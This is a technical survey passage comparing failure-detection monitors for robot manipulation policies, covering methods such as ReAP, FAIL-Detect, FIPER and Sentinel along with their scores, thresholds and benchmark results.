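| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% | not tested | not tested |

Liu and colleagues kept the number of interventions about equal across methods, so Sirius-RM's better results didn't come simply from more frequent requests for help. They measured workload by dividing the success rate by 1 + H/T, where H is the amount of human intervention and T is the number of time steps. If people controlled a quarter of the steps, a 100% success rate would give a score of 0.80. Sirius-RM scored 16% better than the baselines on average, though it did worse in the first round because of the constant supervision. As defined, the measure counts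 interventions, so it seems to ignore the time a person spends watching after a false alarm.

The researchers also found that the values from ThriftyDAgger's critic tended to improve as the task progressed, whatever the actual risk. With a fixed threshold, the critic raised too many false alarms early in a task and missed failures near the end.

In a separate test, a person watched every run and took over when the robot seemed about to fail. The steps that Sirius-RM flagged overlapped by 21% to 32% with the steps that the takeovers marked as failures, measured as the number of steps in both sets divided by the number in either. For the best baseline on each task, the overlap was 8% to 20%. This comparison favors a monitor that learned from takeovers, yet the overlap for Sirius-RM was still below a third. Only one person supervised each task, so the classifier may have learned that person's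 habits.

### Sirius-Fleet: one world model for many tasks

A year later, *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2024) extended the idea to robots that perform many tasks. Its system, Sirius-Fleet, trains one world model on recordings of all the tasks and then freezes it. Only the failure classifiers and novelty checks are specific to a task, and they are small enough to update after every round. Sharing the world model also made it more accurate. On each of the five listed tasks, its prediction error was between a quarter and almost two-thirds lower than that of a model trained on that task alone.

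Unlike Sirius-RM's world model, Sirius-Fleet's predicts from past images without taking an action as input. It can learn how a situation usually continues, but it can't give different scores to two actions the policy might take from the same state.

The other change concerns the threshold of the novelty check, which loosens for tasks that the robot performs well and tightens for tasks in which people often intervene. The threshold is a percentile of the distances measured on familiar data, and it ranges from about the 77th to the 94th. (The formula as printed does the reverse of what the text describes. The two agree if its variable is the share of steps *without* human control, which is also what the accompanying graph shows.)

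The team ran three rounds on 12 groups of simulated kitchen tasks and 10 real tasks. Robots and people together succeeded more than 95% of the time in both settings. The policy on its own improved by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real robot. Agreement between the alarms and human takeovers ranged from 99% on placing a mug in a coffee machine to 45% on turning off a faucet. On every listed task, agreement was higher with the failure classifier and the novelty check together than with either alone.

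### ReAP: scoring the present and the future on one scale

ReAP (Liu and colleagues, a different group, October 2026) works with any policy and doesn't need human takeovers. It takes camera images and the policy's proposed action chunk as input, and it learns from runs labeled only as successes or failures.

In the first stage, a detector learns to recognize failure in the current images. A pretrained image network, which stays frozen, turns the camera views into features. A trainable network condenses these into a short list of numbers, z, and a final layer called the head converts z into a risk between 0 and 1. The training label is 0 throughout a successful run. In a failed run of T frames, it rises in a straight line:

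y(t) = t / (T − 1)

A failed run on one of the simulated benchmarks lasts 535 frames, so its label rises from 0 at the start to 0.5 at frame 267 and 1 at the end. These labels are a rough guess, since a robot may drop an object at frame 50 or frame 500, but they avoid marking the ordinary opening of a failed run as a failure. Labeling every frame of a failed run 1 instead lowered the detector's bTWA from 0.671 to 0.465, because its alarms came very late. The alarms were probably late because similar frames had different labels, a problem Chef Robotics also ran into.

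The second stage freezes the whole detector and trains a predictor. Given the current z and the next H proposed actions (H is 10 for most policies), the predictor estimates what z will be after those actions. Its training loss has one term for the distance between the predicted z and the z the detector computes from the actual later images, and another for the error in the resulting risk. The frozen head then scores the predicted z as it would a real one, so a risk of 0.7 means the same thing for the present and the future.

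The predictor did best when trained with both loss terms, reaching a bTWA of 0.683. Training on risk alone gave 0.642, and training only to match the future z gave 0.493, no better than a monitor that never raises an alarm.

At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if either branch does. Each branch has a threshold that varies over the course of the task. Liu and colleagues set it by averaging the scores of successful runs at each point and adding a margin, which is wider where those scores vary more. The length of a run isn't known in advance, so the monitor uses the average length of the successful runs instead.

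Either branch can raise the alarm, so if each flags at most a share α of successful runs, the two together may flag up to 2α. ReAP also uses plain quantiles without the small-sample correction of conformal calibration, so even a single branch may exceed α. In one test with α = 0.15, the combined monitor caught 62 of 75 failures by the OpenVLA policy and raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successes, or 28%. With the π0 policy and the same α, it caught 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms on 3 of 90 successes, or about 3%. An engineer who set α to 0.15 would therefore have to measure the actual false-alarm rate before relying on the monitor.

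### How ReAP compares

The main tests covered four combinations of policy and benchmark in simulation. Each cell below shows the result of the baseline with the highest bTWA in that setting, then ReAP's, averaged over five values of α. SAFE reads the policy's internal activations, and RND is a novelty detector.

| Policy and benchmark | Strongest baseline | bTWA | Balanced accuracy | Detection time (lower is earlier) |
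|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | SAFE-MLP | 0.622, 0.701 | 0.687, 0.770 | 0.641, 0.326 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | SAFE-MLP | 0.758, 0.780 | 0.869, 0.865 | 0.378, 0.395 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | RND | 0.667, 0.701 | 0.733, 0.785 | 0.636, 0.306 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | SAFE-LSTM | 0.578, 0.651 | 0.636, 0.779 | 0.800, 0.592 |

ReAP's advantage is mostly that its alarms come early. In three of the four settings, at least one other monitor had higher balanced accuracy. To check whether the alarms came early enough, Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate when each failed LIBERO-10 run first went wrong. Among the failures ReAP detected, its alarm came before that moment by an average of 8% of the run (about 43 frames) for OpenVLA and 4.5% for π0. The model's estimates of these moments are approximate.

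On a real two-armed robot, ReAP had the highest bTWA for stacking plates (0.818, against 0.801 for the next best) and for picking up cubes (0.718 against 0.668). On cloth folding, it scored lower than SAFE-MLP (0.603 against 0.624) but had better balanced accuracy (0.713 against 0.688). Each task had only 40 test runs, and the differences on plates and cloth are too small to rank the monitors. The plate-stacking policy succeeds 75% of the time, so about ten of its runs would have been failures, and catching one more of them at the very start would add 0.05 to the score. ReAP ran live during these tests, but its alarms didn't stop the robot.

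The detector takes about 10 milliseconds and doesn't have to wait for the policy. The predictor runs after the policy because it needs the proposed actions. The policy and predictor together take 81 milliseconds, 67 of which are spent on the policy.

ReAP transfers less well to new tasks. After training on seven LIBERO-10 tasks, it had a bTWA of 0.568 on the other three. That was still the highest in the comparison, but not far above the 0.5 of a monitor that does nothing. It transfers better between policies. A monitor trained on OpenVLA's runs scored 0.746 on π0, compared with 0.780 for one trained on π0 itself.

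### Does the action make the difference?

Liu and colleagues ran two tests to isolate the role of the action, using only the predictor branch with OpenVLA. The branch's bTWA was 0.683 with the true actions. It dropped to 0.618 when they replaced the actions with those from a different run of the same task without retraining the predictor, and to 0.520 when they set all actions to zero and retrained it.

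The shuffling test is the more convincing of the two. A predictor given zeros in place of actions still receives all the information available to the detector, which scores 0.671 without any actions. The retrained predictor's score of 0.520 therefore suggests that it learned badly, and the drop probably overstates how much information the actions carry. Shuffling is also limited because it gives the predictor image-action pairs that were not in its training data.

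It also isn't clear that the action is useful because it lets the monitor look ahead. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so in these tests the predictor looked only one control step ahead, when the scene has hardly changed. With π0, predicting 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 steps ahead made little difference, with bTWA between 0.736 and 0.755. An odd action may be useful partly as a sign that the policy has become unreliable, regardless of the action's physical effect.

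Adding the predictor to the detector also helped only modestly overall, raising bTWA by 0.01 to 0.03 in the four simulated settings. Of the 75 failures in the OpenVLA test above, the predictor alone caught 17 and the detector alone caught 4. With π0, the detector alone caught 9 and the predictor alone caught 4. The failures that only the predictor caught include runs in which the scene still looked fine, while those that only the detector caught include runs in which objects had already tipped over.

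### ContactGuard: one check before the gripper closes

Most frames of a run don't precede anything decisive, which may be why prediction adds so little on average. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) uses prediction only just before a grasp, when it should matter most. The monitor scans each proposed action chunk for a command to close the gripper. Half a second before the planned closure, a world model predicts the next 30 steps under the planned actions, ending half a second after the closure. A linear classifier estimates the probability of failure from the predicted latent state, and the robot aborts the grasp if that probability is too high.

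The world model learns from unlabeled recordings. Only the linear classifier needs labels, which come from about 250 grasp attempts in each setting. The policy stays unchanged, and the monitor takes only the planned actions from it.

A monitor that aborts grasps is hard to test, because nobody finds out whether an aborted grasp would have failed. Zheng and colleagues instead paused the robot for five seconds at each alarm, with the gripper still open, and then let it continue. They ran 50 live trials in each of four settings. The last three columns compare the AUROC of monitors that use the same image network and labels but different information.

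| Object | Failures caught | Good grasps flagged | AUROC, current images | AUROC, images and planned actions | AUROC, predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 88% | 8% | 0.829 | 0.875 | 0.960 |
| Box | 100% | 25% | 0.843 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Pencil | 86% | 11% | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.930 |
| Towel | 76% | 4% | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.904 |

This is better evidence for prediction than ReAP's tests provide. The predicted result was more informative than the current images in every setting. Comparing it with the middle AUROC column tests whether a monitor needs a world model at all or could learn directly from images and actions. Prediction was clearly better than the direct approach for the cup and the pencil, but practically tied with it for the box and the towel. Replacing the linear classifier with larger networks didn't help the direct approach, which fits the idea that 250 labeled grasps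 are too few to teach a network how actions change the scene.

Zheng and colleagues also replaced the actions in successful attempts with actions from failed ones, keeping the images the same. The predicted probability of failure generally went up. It barely changed on average when they instead shifted the original actions forward by five frames, or about a sixth of a second. The test shows that the score depends on the action, but it can't show whether the new scores were right, because the robot never executed the altered actions.

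A complete check takes about 22 milliseconds, less than the 33 milliseconds between control steps. However, ContactGuard cannot recover after an abort, and its trigger works only for events that an engineer can identify in the commands, such as a closing gripper.

### Foresight: remembering what the robot has already done

Even a perfect prediction of a single action's result can leave it unclear whether the robot is failing. A toy lying on the table is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after the robot has tried to lift it, and correct again once the robot has put it down. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore score the whole history of predictions. Their world model builds on V-JEPA 2-AC, which was pretrained on large amounts of video and then on robot recordings. They freeze its visual encoder and train a new action-conditioned predictor for each benchmark. At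 each decision, a small transformer takes the new predicted latent state together with the earlier ones and outputs the failure score.

The longest benchmark, BEHAVIOR-1K, has simulated household tasks that average 8,557 steps. Foresight's balanced accuracy there was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best baseline, though its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.76 versus 0.72). On the much shorter LIBERO-Long, Foresight's balanced accuracy was 0.94 and the best baseline's was 0.88, but a baseline had a higher AUROC than Foresight. Zhang and colleagues report each method at whichever α gave it the best balanced accuracy, which probably inflates every method's results.

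The monitor performed much worse without memory. A version that scored each prediction separately had a balanced accuracy of 0.56 on BEHAVIOR-1K. On real robots with four different policies, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.59, while the full version's was between 0.79 and 0.93. ReAP also scores single moments and did well on its own benchmarks, but nobody has tested it on tasks this long.

Foresight depends on which policy produced its training data, even though it doesn't use the policy's internals. A monitor trained on runs of π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.94 on a simpler policy called ACT, but one trained on ACT had an AUROC of only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 often recovers from mistakes, for example by picking up the second toy first and then going back for the one it missed. ACT rarely does this, so a monitor trained only on ACT may classify the start of a recovery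 as a failure.

Foresight is also slow. Each check takes about 184 milliseconds on a data-center processor, according to figures Liu and colleagues cite. That is fast enough for a policy that plans a new chunk twice a second, but too slow to check every control step, as ContactGuard can.

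## Detectors trained only on successful runs: FAIL-Detect

ReAP and Foresight learn from failed runs, and Sirius-RM learns from human takeovers, but such records never cover every way a policy can fail. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a single policy failing in six ways at one simple task, putting a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up on the peg at one of three wrong tilts, or never left the table. A classifier trained on five of these kinds of failure might miss the sixth.

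Successful runs are easier to get than failed ones, since an imitation policy already comes with successful demonstrations. FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues developed at the Toyota Research Institute, learns from successes alone. The drawback is that its score measures how unfamiliar a situation is rather than how dangerous it is.

FAIL-Detect reduces the policy's inputs, its outputs or both to one score per time step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Xu and colleagues compared nine kinds of score, including the jerkiness of the planned motion and the cluster-based novelty check from Sirius-Fleet. The two best overall were random network distillation and a new score called logpZO.

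### Two ways to score unfamiliarity

Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks that receive the same input. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on data from successful demonstrations. The target computes an arbitrary function, so the predictor can match it only on inputs similar to its training data. The score is the squared distance between their outputs:

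RND score = ‖f_target(O, A) − f_predictor(O, A)‖²

Here O is the current observation (image features and the robot's joint and gripper readings), and A is the proposed action chunk. Because the networks receive both, the score can rise for an unusual action in a familiar scene.

logpZO uses a flow model, a network that learns a velocity at every point in a space. Following these velocities from time 0 to time 1 turns a sample from one distribution into a sample from another. Many robot policies use flow models to turn random noise into actions. logpZO goes from data to noise. It starts at the observation and follows the learned velocities f to a noise vector Z:

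Z = O + ∫₀¹ f(xₛ, s) ds, starting from x₀ = O

logpZO score = ‖Z‖²

For observations like those in the demonstrations, Z approximately follows a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−‖Z‖²/2). A large score therefore means that Z is unlikely under that distribution. In the nut task, an observation has 274 numbers. The squared length of a standard Gaussian vector of that size averages 274, with a standard deviation of about 23, so a score of 400 would be more than five standard deviations above the mean.

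The exact density of the observation requires another term:

log p(O) = log p(Z) + ∫₀¹ ∇·f(xₛ, s) ds

The integral corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around the observation, and it is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. Xu and colleagues also tested the full version with this correction, called lopO, but logpZO worked better. Without the correction, logpZO no longer measures the probability density of the observation itself. The flow model also isn't trained on unusual observations, so it may not map them to large values of Z.

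### A threshold that changes during the task

Scores often rise and fall over a successful run, for example when the gripper blocks the camera. A fixed threshold has to sit above the highest normal peak, which makes it too loose for the rest of the task. FAIL-Detect instead calculates a threshold for each time step from successful runs of the policy, divided into two groups:

1. In the first group, compute the average score μₜ at each time step t.
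2. In the same group, discard the most extreme runs and find the largest remaining deviation from the average at each step. This is the normal spread, sₜ.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest value of (score − μₜ)/sₜ over the entire run.
4. Let h be the value that a share 1 − α of these maxima do not exceed. The threshold at step t is μₜ + h·sₜ.

(The paper's appendix prints the subtraction in step 3 the other way round, which would measure dips below the average. An upper threshold needs the order given here.)

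Suppose the score averages 10 with a spread of 2 while the arm moves freely, and 30 with a spread of 5 while it inserts a part. If h is 1.4, the threshold is 12.8 during free movement and 37 during insertion. A score of 20 during free movement would then trigger an alarm, but it would not with a fixed threshold of 37.

A new successful run from the same conditions stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α. This is the usual conformal guarantee for whole runs, and it doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

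The threshold depends on elapsed time rather than the stage of the task, which is a problem if a robot works slowly but correctly. During insertion, the detector may compare the robot's scores with a threshold calculated from runs that were already past that stage.

Xu and colleagues tested the changing threshold by adding it to STAC, an earlier monitor that compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks. On the nut task, where a successful run takes about 151 steps, the average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119. Alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but accuracy, on a measure discussed below, improved in only five.

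### How well FAIL-Detect worked

The simulated tasks were placing the nut, moving a can between bins, assembling a tool frame, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. The researchers also tested each task with the camera jumping 10 cm upward during the run. This lowered the policy's success rate on the nut task from 90% to 63%. Calibration used about 750 to 990 successful runs per task for the main policy, far more than most engineers could collect on a real robot.

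The hardware tests used two Franka arms and at most 30 successful calibration runs per setting. In one task, the robot folded a red towel twice and pushed it to the corner of the table. In some runs a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold, and in others the towel started crumpled with a spatula beside it. The other task was to set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill, sometimes with a green towel, although training had included only white and gray ones.

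The best score in each setting averaged about 75% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on hardware. These figures are optimistic, because an engineer has to choose a score before knowing which one will do best.

logpZO ranked first in 10 of the 16 simulated comparisons and RND in 4, but half of the comparisons used a questionable measure. This "weighted accuracy" multiplies the detection rate by the share of runs that *succeed*, and the share of successes without a false alarm by the share of runs that *fail*. The policy succeeds on 98% of runs in the can task, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 0.98. logpZO did especially well on this measure, while RND was better at balancing detections against false alarms.

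No single α worked best in every setting either. Increasing α from 0.01 to 0.20 raised RND's weighted accuracy from 0.62 to 0.76 on the ordinary nut task but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.79 on the hammer task with the moved camera.

logpZO usually raised its alarm before a successful run would have ended. In the examples that Xu and colleagues show, the alarm came as the nut slipped, as the arms dropped the hammer, or as a fold failed. It therefore recognized failures promptly but did not predict them. The score took at most 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which samples 256 action chunks each time.

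Because the scores measure novelty, some of them flagged every hardware run under changed conditions, including the successful ones, when their thresholds came from ordinary runs. Calibrating on successes from the changed setting helped, but doing so requires new recordings whenever the setting changes. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms were reasonable, because even the successful runs were often slow or jerky. They also found that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple robot readings, such as whether the gripper was open, more than on the images.

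### FIPER: requiring novelty and uncertainty together

FIPER, the monitor from Römer and colleagues that combines novelty with uncertainty in the actions, is meant to avoid alarms over harmless novelty. Its novelty score is a version of RND that uses only observations encoded by the policy's own image encoder, so differences that the encoder discards can't raise the score. Because the encoder stays frozen, a few successful runs are enough to train the predictor.

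The other score measures how scattered the policy's proposed actions are. At each decision, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks, sorts their values into bins and computes the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each bin.

Entropy is a better measure of uncertainty than variance when a task has several good solutions. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and ten bins cover sideways positions from −10 to 10 cm. If half the samples are at −9 cm and half at 9 cm, the variance is 81 cm² and the entropy is 0.69. If the samples are spread evenly over all ten bins, the uncertainty is greater and the entropy rises to 2.30, but the variance drops to about 33 cm².

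FIPER computes the entropy separately for each future step and adds the results, because covering all combinations of steps would take far too many samples. The total leaves out how the steps within a chunk relate to each other. If half the sampled chunks are on each side at every step, the score is the same whether each chunk stays on one side or switches back and forth.

Both scores are summed over a short window to reduce the effect of brief spikes, and both have thresholds that change over time. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so neither its false-alarm rate nor its detection rate can be higher than that of either score alone. For example, it raises no alarm when a policy is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar scene. Sampling is also slow. In a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a VLA took 225 milliseconds per decision with FIPER, compared with 77 with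 logpZO and 67 with no detector.

### VLA-FAIL: two cheap scores, either of which can raise the alarm

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid repeated sampling by using numbers that a vision-language-action model computes anyway, or can compute with one additional pass. Their first score measures how far the features in the network's last layer are from those in the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance:

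d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the current feature vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training features. The formula measures each deviation relative to the normal spread. If a feature normally varies by 10, a deviation of 5 adds only 0.25 to d². If it normally varies by 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 25. (This assumes the features are uncorrelated.) The monitor computes d² for each action position in the chunk and uses the largest.

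The features of a flow-based policy also depend on the random noise from which it generates an action. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the features from the same noise sample every time, so that any change in the score comes from the observation.

The other score compares successive action chunks. The end of the old plan, which the robot never executes, overlaps with the start of the new one. The score is the average disagreement between the two planned gripper positions, divided by how much the planned position varies, so a 1 cm disagreement raises the score more during a slow, precise movement. Robots sometimes change plans during successful runs too, so the monitor smooths the score, with each new value contributing only 10%. After a lasting jump in disagreement, the smoothed score takes seven decisions to move halfway to its new level, or about 3.5 seconds for a policy that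 plans twice a second.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The thresholds are constant because some tasks, including one with a drawer, have run lengths that vary too much for a threshold based on elapsed time.

On real robots, the two scores did well on different tasks, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On a block task with π0.5, plan disagreement scored 0.95, feature distance 0.73 and their combination 0.81. On the drawer task with X-VLA, a smaller policy, they scored 0.83, 0.90 and 0.91 respectively. The combination can do worse than the better of the two scores, but an engineer doesn't have to know in advance which one that will be. With X-VLA, STAC was less consistent. It used 32 samples per decision and scored 0.98 on a cup task but 0.35 on the block task.

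### A surgical detector that checks how the scene changes

Some failures never produce an unusual image. If a camera freezes, each frame looks normal, but the picture no longer changes as the robot moves. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores short sequences of images and actions.

FoMo-FD uses a flow model to learn which image features normally follow from the last four observations and the next four commanded actions. After the robot has carried out the actions, the detector maps the observed features back to noise and measures the squared length of the result, as logpZO does. Unlike logpZO's flow model, this one also receives the recent images and actions, so the score measures whether the change in features was unusual.

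Huang and colleagues trained FoMo-FD without failure data, using 250 successful human demonstrations for each simulated task and 100 for each real one. They then set its alarm threshold with 19 successful policy runs per task, the minimum for a 5% bound on false alarms.

The tests covered two simulated tasks and two on a da Vinci Research Kit, with 320 failed and 80 successful runs. Of the failures, 90 occurred naturally and the researchers caused the rest, for example by restraining the tissue or adding blood to the image. These results use the camera on the robot's wrist, except those for action entropy, which use the policy's actions.

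| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD without actions | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| RND | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| FIPER's action entropy | 29.4% | 0% |

FoMo-FD detected 9 of 10 camera freezes, while logpZO detected one. When the researchers made the gripper drift sideways in a simulated ring task, FoMo-FD detected all 20 failures and logpZO detected none. With these scores, a monitor that required both high novelty and high action entropy, as FIPER does, could have caught at most 29.4% of all failures.

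Detection depends heavily on how the score uses the world model. A score that measured the distance between the observed features and a single prediction from the same model detected only 19.7% of failures, perhaps because several different outcomes can be normal.

FoMo-FD detected 87.8% of natural failures, compared with 98.7% of those the researchers caused, so the overall figure may overstate how well it works. It also depends on a close view, and detected only 46.2% of failures with a fixed camera overlooking the workspace. In replays of the wrist-camera failures, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. One operator supplied all the demonstrations, and the tissue was synthetic.

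Huang and colleagues also tried thresholds that change over time, with mixed results. FoMo-FD's false alarm rate fell from 2.5% to zero, but its detection rate fell to 87.5%. logpZO improved slightly on both measures. Action entropy became much worse, detecting 10% of failures and raising false alarms on 17.5% of successes.

### How the scores did in later tests

Other researchers have since used logpZO, RND and FIPER as baselines for their own monitors. They had to adapt the scores to different policies and had more reason to tune their own methods than the baselines, so their results may understate how well each score can perform.

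*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested logpZO and FIPER's two scores on six simulated tasks with π0.5. When the training data included all six tasks, logpZO separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.904. When it was trained on three tasks and tested on the other three, across all 20 possible splits, its AUROC dropped to 0.634. FIPER's novelty score dropped from 0.874 to 0.661. Novelty scores can be expected to drop like this, because even successful runs of a new task are unfamiliar. FIPER's action entropy doesn't have to learn what a task looks like, and its AUROC was 0.793 on all tasks and 0.843 on unseen ones.

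The drop was less clear on a real arm, where the researchers scored individual moments instead of whole runs. They report an average AUROC of 0.69 for logpZO in both cases, although their six per-task figures for familiar tasks average 0.76. Results also varied widely among familiar tasks, from 0.94 for putting a knife in a bowl to 0.47 for stacking blocks, which is slightly worse than guessing.

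Liu and colleagues compared the same methods with ReAP. Each cell shows balanced accuracy, then average detection time as a fraction of the run.

| Policy and benchmark | RND | logpZO | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.715, 0.596 | 0.531, 0.809 | 0.808, 0.812 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.874, 0.410 | 0.862, 0.454 | 0.866, 0.518 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.733, 0.636 | 0.775, 0.556 | 0.815, 0.493 |
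| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.585, 0.605 | 0.561, 0.771 | 0.597, 0.590 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that novelty-based methods are often accurate but late. However, their detection times include missed failures, so a high detection time can also mean many misses. These figures and the published bTWA are enough to distinguish late detection from misses. With OpenVLA, FIPER was late. It caught about 69% of failures, on average 73% of the way through the run, and raised false alarms on about 7% of successes. ReAP caught about 81%, on average 17% of the way through, but raised false alarms on about 27% of successes. With Fast-WAM, logpZO's main problem was misses. It caught only about 26% of failures, but caught those early.

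The ranking also changed from task to task in the 40-run tests on a real robot. logpZO had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 for stacking plates and 0.632 for picking up cubes, while FIPER had 0.759 and 0.800. On cloth folding, FIPER did little better than chance, at 0.513.

Recalibrating the threshold doesn't solve the problem of new tasks. When Liu and colleagues tested monitors on three unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, they set every threshold with successful runs of those tasks. Balanced accuracy was only 0.592 for logpZO, 0.600 for FIPER and 0.661 for RND. ReAP reached 0.677, so training on failures from other tasks gave it little advantage.

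## Checking consistency and task progress: Sentinel

FAIL-Detect's scores measure how unfamiliar a situation is. A monitor can also check whether a robot's successive plans are consistent. If a policy plans to pass an obstacle on the left and half a second later plans to pass it on the right, something is probably wrong, even in a familiar scene. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor based partly on this idea.

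A policy can also carry out a bad plan consistently. In one simulated task, two robots have to cover an object with a cloth, and the policy tends to fail by letting go of it too early. Agia and colleagues therefore divide failures into erratic ones, in which the plans keep changing, and task-progression failures, in which the robot acts consistently but doesn't get closer to finishing. Sentinel runs a separate detector for each type and raises an alarm if either detector does. The detector for erratic failures has to be fast because an erratic robot may hit something, while the other can be slow because a stalled robot can usually wait. Building Sentinel takes only successful rollouts and a written description of the task.

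### Comparing successive plans

The detector for erratic failures is STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. Agia and colleagues tested it on diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action chunk. Each chunk covers 16 steps, and in most tasks the robot executes four of them before planning again. The last 12 steps of the old plan therefore cover the same moments as the first 12 steps of the new one.

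Two single chunks can differ by chance even when the policy is working well. STAC therefore samples 32 or 256 chunks at each decision and compares the old batch with the new one over the shared steps. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are plans from the old batch, and b and b′ are plans from the new one. The similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β) is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones, and β sets how quickly it falls. D is near 0 when both batches have the same distribution. STAC adds up the distances over the whole rollout, so slight but persistent jitter also counts.

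Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. For simplicity, let two plans have a similarity of 1 if they pass on the same side and 0 otherwise. If the share of plans that pass on the left changes from p to q, then D = 2(p − q)².

| Policy | Share of plans passing on the left, at five decisions | Distances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on the left | 50%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
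| Keeps switching | 90%, 10%, 90%, 10%, 90% | 1.28, 1.28, 1.28, 1.28 | 5.12 |

With a threshold of 2, STAC raises an alarm for the switching policy at the third decision, when the total reaches 2.56.

The variance of the sampled plans would be misleading here. If left counts as 1 and right as 0, the variance is 0.25 at the first decision of the policy that settles, but only 0.09 at every decision of the policy that keeps switching. Agia and colleagues saw a similar problem on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot can push a T-shaped block into place in several ways. Variance was high in both successes and failures, and STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%.

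STAC can miss a policy that dithers, though. A policy that kept a 50% chance of going left would score zero, even though it picks a side at random each time it plans and could dither in front of the obstacle. Normally the first step to the left makes left more likely at the next decision, which ends the dithering.

### Setting the threshold

The total never decreases, so if it is below the threshold at the end of a rollout, it was below the threshold throughout. Conformal calibration therefore needs only the final totals of successful rollouts. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these totals, using 50 successes for each simulated task and ten for the real one. Ten is too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. They also left out successes in which the robot jittered or otherwise behaved unacceptably, so the guarantee doesn't cover those rollouts. Calibrating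 on the policy's training demonstrations instead caused many more false alarms, which they attribute to the policy reaching states that the demonstrations don't contain.

Römer and colleagues pointed out that a running total also tends to be higher in failed rollouts because they last longer. That can't be the whole reason for STAC's results, because the competing scores were running totals too, and one of them, summed variance, detected only 26% of failures in the main box-closing test.

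### A vision-language model as a judge of progress

To detect task-progression failures, Sentinel sends a vision-language model the video so far, at about one frame per second. The prompt describes the task in detail and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. It instructs the model to write its own questions about the robot's motion, answer them, compare the progress with the time left, and finish with "ok" or "failure." It also states that the robot moves slowly and that the model should answer "failure" only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time. The model described the videos more accurately when it wrote its own questions than when the researchers supplied them.

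GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer. The covering task has a time limit of 13 seconds, so a typical answer would arrive after the rollout had ended. Agia and colleagues ran the detectors on recorded rollouts. Their detection times seem to leave out this delay, since one of GPT-4o's average detection times is only 5.6 seconds.

A single image was not enough to judge progress. On the box-closing task, all three models tested wrongly flagged at least 93% of successful rollouts when they saw only the latest frame. Video helped, but the best model depended on the task. GPT-4o flagged 9% of successes on the box-closing task and 95% on the object-covering task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 65% and 16%. A majority vote over three prompts, two of which included examples of success, lowered Claude's false-alarm rate on the covering task to 7%. An engineer would need test rollouts, including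 some failures, to choose a model and prompt.

Those models date from 2024. Current ones are much stronger in general, but the poor results in Tabbara and colleagues' 2026 test suggest that they may still be unreliable at this job.

### Each detector alone and both together

In the box-closing task, two simulated mobile robots fold in three lids. In the real-world task, a one-armed mobile robot pushes a chair under a table. Some tests used boxes of unfamiliar sizes, or put the chair or the object to be covered in an unfamiliar starting position. Each cell shows the share of failures detected, then the share of successful runs that triggered a false alarm. The vision-language model is GPT-4o, except in the covering task, which uses Claude with the majority vote.

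| Task and main type of failure | STAC | Vision-language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box closing, erratic | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Box closing, no progress | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% |
| Covering an object, no progress | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

Agia and colleagues report that the pair detects 18% more failures than either detector alone, but in the table it beats the better detector by only 1 to 10 percentage points. The pair is useful mainly because the better detector changes from row to row, and an engineer may not know in advance how a policy will fail. However, the pair also raises more false alarms. On erratic box-closing failures, adding GPT-4o lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91%. The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes, so each 10% in that row is one rollout.

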